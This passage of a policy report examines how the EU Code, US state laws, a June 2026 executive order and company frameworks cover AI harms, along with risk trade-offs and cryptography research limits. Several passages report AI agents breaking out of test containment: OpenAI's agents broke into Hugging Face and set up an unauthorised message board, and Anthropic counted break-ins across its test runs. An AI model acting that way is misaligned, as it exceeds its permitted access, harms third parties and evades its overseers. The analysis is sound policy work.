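The EU penalties come from the Act because the Code is voluntary. All three states also require a developer to alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorneys general can sue for the penalties in the table, so victims cannot use these laws to claim compensation.

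The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million. In New York or Illinois, the maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.015% of that revenue. A state fine that small is unlikely to change the company's plans, although the publicity might.

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. There is no public evidence that anyone was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or that the damage came close to $1 billion. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether this rule covered the break-in would depend partly on whether the agents' unauthorised message board counted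 as deception.

The Code is more likely to cover the breach because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and applies both during development and after release. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July.

Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they reviewed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

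### Federal action in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains the process. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

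A May draft would have allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also says it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The order separately directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use agents to access data unlawfully for criminal purposes (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). This provision targets deliberate attacks, so it would not obviously help in a case like Hugging Face.

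Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

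Export controls let the government act quickly, but they give developers and the public little idea which harms would justify blocking a model. The cyber benchmark is classified, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge whether the government treats similar models alike.

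### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind track

Company frameworks matter more now that state laws can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The table shows the risks that three leading developers tracked.

| Risk | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
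|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No; dropped persuasion in April 2025 | No | Yes; added in September 2025 |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion. When the company removed that category, it said it would instead deal with the risk through measures such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Those measures may suit persuasion better than a capability threshold, because the effect of a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and how many people it reaches. But they don't address small open models, which anyone can train to persuade.

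None of the 12 frameworks lists employment or electricity demand. That isn't surprising, since a developer can make a model refuse to help with a weapon more easily than it can make the model refuse to help a customer who plans to hire fewer graduates.

The frameworks also use different baselines to measure uplift, the additional help a model gives someone trying to cause harm. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the help available from 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, the standard doesn't fall as rival models improve. Several other companies compare their models' risk with the risk competitors' models already pose, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

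*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They tended to test for a fixed list of dangers, so their frameworks could miss a new kind of harm. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. But vague promises weaken the state laws, because a court will find it hard to decide whether a company has broken a commitment to act "as appropriate".

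### How the instruments cover the six categories

In the table, "covered" means that an instrument directs someone to assess the main harm in the category, however well or badly they do it. The three state laws share a column because they use the same definition. "Company frameworks" means the three compared above.

| Category | EU Code | State laws | June 2026 order | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
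| Cyber capability | Covered: cyber offence is a named risk (Appendix 1.4) | Partly covered: clause B, unsupervised attacks only | Covered: the benchmark measures cyber capability | Covered: all three track it |
| Agent actions | Covered: loss of control is a named risk (Appendix 1.4) | Partly covered: clauses B and C, very large incidents only | Not covered: the benchmark does not test whether agents obey limits | Partly covered: only Google DeepMind tracks misalignment |
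| Biosecurity | Covered: CBRN is a named risk (Appendix 1.4) | Covered: clause A | Not covered: the benchmark measures only cyber capability | Covered: all three track it |
| Labour | Partly covered: economic security is an example to consider (Appendix 1.1) | Not covered: no clause includes lost work | Not covered: no test of effects on jobs | Not covered: no such category |
| Information | Partly covered: manipulation is a named risk (Appendix 1.4), but ordinary false answers are not | Partly covered: clause B, unsupervised fraud only | Not covered: no test of persuasion or accuracy | Partly covered: only Google DeepMind tracks manipulation |
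| Power grid | Partly covered: attacks on infrastructure (Appendix 1.4), but not demand | Partly covered: clause B, unsupervised attacks only | Partly covered: cyber defence of infrastructure, but not demand | Partly covered: attacks only, through the cyber category |

Some of the partial marks overstate the coverage. The state laws clearly cover information harm only through clause B, which includes theft by false pretence. The clause would apply only if an AI system committed the fraud without meaningful human oversight and took more than $1 billion in a single incident, 40 times the loss at Arup. The executive order covers cyber capability but relies on developers to volunteer their models.

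### Who governs the rest

Older laws and authorities cover much of what these instruments leave out. Consumer protection authorities perhaps have the widest reach. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whatever technology a company uses and without having to prove a catastrophe. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach relies on the state's general unfair competition law. A 2024 FTC rule also prohibits impersonating businesses and government agencies, which covers some voice-cloning fraud.

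Election law is more fragmented. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided against writing new rules for AI and said its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applied to any technology. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. State election officials correct false information about voting, and New York and other states have separate laws on synthetic media and chatbots. These powers cover candidates, calls and advertisements better than a chatbot's wrong answers in private conversations.

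FERC, NERC, state regulators and grid operators share responsibility for large electrical loads. Their rules depend mainly on how much power a site draws, so the rules don't have to define frontier AI.

Labour departments have the least power over the cause of the harm. They can require notice of mass layoffs and support people who lose their jobs, but an American employer generally does not need their permission to automate work or stop hiring. Some states have considered bills on automated decision-making (ZwillGen, 2025). Such rules could protect job applicants from unfair algorithms but would not help if the vacancy no longer existed.

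Biosecurity also has rules that don't depend on AI, such as the federal requirements for DNA screening.

### Whether frontier laws should stay narrow

Supporters of narrow laws argue that governments need information only developers have. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* emphasises disclosure of what models can do and how companies manage catastrophic risk. A labour ministry can count jobs without a developer's help, but a health agency would find it much harder to learn what information about pathogens an unreleased model can provide. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and found that large companies' voluntary reporting was inconsistent.

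Legislators can also agree more easily on a short list of severe harms. Illinois's bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A law that also specified who should pay for automation, or which political messages are misleading, would probably have divided them.

Some opponents think even narrow rules go too far. Around the time of the executive order, the White House said it was not overseeing models because such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models is hard to reconcile with that position. Companies also face overlapping state rules, and CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* quotes a statement that frontier safety would be best handled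 federally. The three states' shared definition reduces this problem, and each state can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard.

Other critics think the laws are too narrow, and some evidence suggests that the harms they omit need attention. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used 19 public safety tests to grade nine developers on the EU Code's four named risks. Harmful manipulation, the risk that the state laws mostly leave out, was the weakest area for seven of them. Anthropic's models, for example, scored 59.8 out of 100 on manipulation and 85.7 on CBRN weapons. The tests cover the four risks unevenly and measure how models respond, not how many people they harm.

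Another gap is that the state laws don't cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, even if it can help with a serious attack. Attackers already use cheap open models. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks that need new legislation.

The critics' strongest argument is that developers have to report only very large incidents. A state can leave employment to its labour department, but no other authority routinely receives reports of near misses inside AI companies. Requiring developers to report serious unauthorised access, even when nobody is hurt, would help regulators notice a pattern before it led to a catastrophe. The law would also stay focused on frontier developers, so legislators would not have to agree on jobs or political speech first.

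## Why a measure against one harm can miss or worsen another

Laws leave out some harms because of how legislators define harm. A measure can also miss a harm by acting at the wrong step in the causal chain, and some measures make a different harm worse.

### Five measures and six causal chains

The table shows how five kinds of measure affect the six chains. "Yes" means the measure acts on an important step, "partly" means it reaches only some forms of the harm, and "no" means it leaves the chain almost unchanged. The entries are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

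| Category | Testing and restricting models before release | Incident reporting | Strengthening the target | Rules on data centres | Support for workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Partly: criminals can use open models | Yes: a warning lets other targets prepare | Yes: patches and backups work against any attacker | No | No |
| Agent actions | Partly: too late for harm done during testing | Yes: near misses reveal weak containment | Partly: secure systems keep agents out, but users may let them in | No | No |
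| Biosecurity | Partly: refusals stop some users | Partly: useful for failed safeguards, late for an outbreak | Yes: DNA screening and public health | No | No |
| Labour | No: a safe model can still replace workers | No: there is no single incident | No | No: strict limits would also cost construction jobs | Yes: replaces some lost income, but not lost openings |
| Information | Partly: anyone can train a small open model to persuade | Partly: records fraud, but not a slow loss of trust | Partly: call-back checks and signed footage | No | No |
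| Power grid | Partly: attacks, but not demand | Partly: explains sudden load losses, but not shortages | Partly: protects control systems, but adds no supply | Yes: demand and sudden load loss | No |

A release test cannot stop harm done during testing, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Requiring more tests could add to that harm. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another million runs would produce about 43 more break-ins. The true rate depends on how well a developer isolates its tests, so a law that requires testing should also require containment.

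A model that passes every safety test can still displace workers and draw power. It may do more of both than an unreliable model, because employers are more willing to give work to software they trust.

Rules on data centres affect almost nothing outside the grid because they depend on how much power a site uses. A limit strict enough to slow the training of new models would have wider effects, but criminals and employers could still use existing models.

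Strengthening the target appears to address the most categories of harm, but only because it combines programmes that have little in common. Backing up a hospital's data does not protect anyone from a biological virus, and a vaccine does not protect a power company's control system. Each programme needs its own money and staff.

### Four reasons for the gaps

A measure against one harm can miss another because the second harm must be controlled at a different point, involves a different actor, builds up too gradually to cross the measure's threshold, or falls under a different regulator.

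A control point is useful only if the harm has to pass through it. Everyone who uses a closed model goes through its developer, so a filter there can stop both a fraudster and someone asking how to make a pathogen. But job losses depend on employers' decisions, which the developer doesn't control.

The people who could prevent a harm are often not the people who suffer it. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues held AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing AI risks, but judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable. The researchers describe this as a form of moral hazard, meaning that someone takes less care because others suffer the harm. For example, a data centre's owner decides how its backup system responds to a voltage dip, but everyone on the grid bears the risk.

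Single-incident thresholds exclude gradual harm even when the total is large. At the FBI's average of about $40,000 per complaint, 25,000 AI-related frauds would cost $1 billion, yet none would meet California's threshold.

Regulators also have limited mandates. For example, a labour department cannot tell a data centre how to stay connected during a grid fault, and an energy regulator has no reason to ask how a new data centre will affect clerical jobs. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, found that state committees discussed AI largely sector by sector and covered risks in much less depth than benefits. For government services, benefits came up in 83% of cases and risks in 47%.

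A graduate who cannot find a first job may face all four problems. The developer's safety tests don't cover hiring, the employer has no duty to replace the opening, no single event crosses a threshold, and the labour department cannot order anyone to hire.

### When reducing one risk raises another

In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) studied health and environmental policies that created new dangers while reducing old ones. They call the risk a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and a risk the policy increases a countervailing risk. They distinguish four types of trade-off, according to whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

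| Trade-off | Kind of harm | People affected | Possible example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Limits on hacking models slow the repair of flaws in the networks they were meant to protect |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A strict biology filter makes an attack less likely but delays a vaccine against a natural disease |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A data centre refused in one region strains the grid in another |
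| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A data centre burns gas on site, which spares the grid but pollutes the air nearby |

One of the book's cases is the US fuel economy standard for cars. Esty's 1996 review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, summarises Graham's argument that the standard encouraged manufacturers to build smaller cars, which raised the risk of injury and death in crashes. Drivers also travelled further because each mile cost less, which offset some of the fuel savings.

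A policy can still be worthwhile if it creates a countervailing risk. Another chapter considers people who eat more fish to avoid heart disease and so take in more toxic chemicals. The added cancer risk is tiny compared with the benefit, so eating the fish is usually still the better choice. A decision-maker has to compare the two risks, and may find a third option that lowers the total. Graham and Wiener call such an option "risk-superior", as Briggle explains in *Tradeoffs*.

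Critics of regulation can misuse this kind of argument, because almost any rule has some side effect. Esty reports that environmentalists saw some proposals for risk analysis as a covert way to deregulate, though he thought the solution was better analysis. In *Redistributing Risk* (1985), Whipple warned that regulation may merely move risk around, but conceded that many, perhaps most, safety measures work without conspicuously shifting it. An AI company that opposes a rule because of a side effect should therefore have to show that the effect is likely and large.

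### Limits on hacking models

Limiting models that can find software flaws is the strongest AI example of a measure against one harm that can worsen another, because defenders need the same skill. In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter also said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

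A simple model shows when a limit helps. Suppose somebody eventually finds every serious flaw, and attackers and defenders search independently at steady rates a and d. The share of flaws that attackers find first, F, is then:

F = a / (a + d)

| Policy | Attackers' rate (a) | Defenders' rate (d) | Attackers find first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Limits on everyone: attackers lose 50%, defenders 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 45% |
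| Trusted access: attackers lose 50%, defenders 10% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 16% |

These rates are invented, but in general a limit helps by this measure only if it slows attackers by a larger proportion than it slows defenders. It may slow attackers less because they can switch to open or stolen models, which a law-abiding company might avoid.

Trusted access is meant to solve this problem. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But deciding whom to trust is difficult. A large software maker can easily prove who it is, while an independent researcher or a small hospital's only technician may not get access.

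If broad limits slow everyone's search, organisations have more time to replace weak systems before anyone attacks them. The model leaves out this benefit, which is central to the dispute over cryptography.

### The dispute over cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and lets a computer check who sent it. Governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. AI can help by testing the new methods before people depend on them. In July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the finding affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly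 be a better time for AI to become good at such work.

Later discoveries concerned cryptography that people already rely on. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that Google had paused too and that Anthropic had been holding back since October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

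OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that does not mention a pause. The companies say that researchers at each of them, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies reported them to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and have brought forward their own planned move to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to mid-2027.

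The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies, but opposes slowing the research itself because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest could make the same argument.

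The public is in danger from the day an adversary can exploit a weakness in the old cryptography until important systems stop depending on it. A pause helps if it delays the adversary by more than it delays the replacement. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the American work, according to VandeHei. If theft is the adversary's quickest route, a pause could delay the adversary, who can't steal research that nobody has done.

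If the adversary can make the same discovery independently, a pause mainly deprives defenders of warning. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead, although the lead in code-breaking may differ from the lead in general ability.

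The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first, according to Reuters. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, sided with the agency's critics: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. The NSA disputes the reports that it requested a pause, saying it wants to protect the laboratories from foreign spies and does not seek to slow technological progress (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

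On 8 December Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography (CBS News, *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*, 2026). The ban has no exemption for customers whom Anthropic has vetted for security work, although one could protect defenders. Anthropic expects the ban to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Those sessions could still include much of the field's most important research. Anthropic concedes that the ban may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) argues that such safeguards could obstruct the engineers who have to repair cryptographic weaknesses.

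Withholding a method until systems have moved to safer cryptography is easier to justify than stopping the research, because it keeps instructions from attackers while still allowing defenders to be warned. The case for a pause depends on how easily someone could steal the results, which outsiders cannot judge. If researchers abroad find the same weaknesses within a few months, Goldwasser's objection will look much stronger.

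### Local limits on data centres

Suppose a county in PJM's territory refuses a 200 MW data centre, and the developer builds it in another PJM county. Total demand on the grid stays the same, and so does the capacity price in most auctions. Households in the first county may avoid noise and new power lines, but they will probably pay the same for capacity.

If a refused project moves to a different grid with spare generation, the shortage in PJM eases and hardly anyone loses. If supply there is also tight, the move only transfers the risk. Esty describes a similar problem with waste incinerators, where a well-organised community keeps one out and a less influential community gets it instead. Rules that apply across a whole grid are harder to escape than a county's refusal. Researchers could measure the effect of refusals by tracking which projects developers move, shrink or cancel.

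### Measures that help with several harms

Safeguards on a model can reduce several risks at once. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective but points out that sophisticated users can turn to open models.

Incident reporting also helps against more than one category of harm. One report of an agent escaping its sandbox could help other developers, possible victims and grid operators who plan to use agents. But companies may report less if every admission could become evidence in a lawsuit, and a detailed report published too early could help attackers. Confidential reporting to a regulator would reduce both problems, but the public would learn less.

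Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims about a model's abilities in hacking and biology and its obedience to limits, but they depend on the developer for access. Their tests also carry risks, as AISI's testing of Mythos 5 showed, so evaluators need the same containment rules as developers.

### Model safeguards or a more resilient society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would put more of the defence downstream, for example in email filters. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations is hard to enforce and creates single points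 of failure. Their idea of resilience includes a free press and fair labour markets, so it could cover gradual harms that tests before a model's release miss.

Rescorla reaches a similar conclusion about misuse, recommending that policymakers focus on its downstream impacts. Many resilience measures are also useful even if the feared attack never comes. Tested backups, for example, help after an ordinary hardware failure.

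The main objection is that resilience takes time and is unevenly distributed. A bank can patch within hours, while a small water company may need years to replace old controllers. Rescorla himself thinks cybersecurity currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. For an engineered epidemic, recovery is a poor substitute for prevention because nobody can reverse the first deaths. It would be reckless to drop a filter that stops some attackers just because it cannot stop them all.

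Restricting the best models and improving defences can work together, because the restrictions give defenders time. Rescorla puts the historical lag between the leading closed models and the best Chinese ones, which are open, at roughly six months to a year. If that lag holds, defenders have about that long after a new capability is restricted before anyone can download something similar. Organisations can install patches and remove exposed passwords in six months, but replacing a hospital's old equipment or expanding vaccine production takes longer, so that work has to start before the dangerous model exists.
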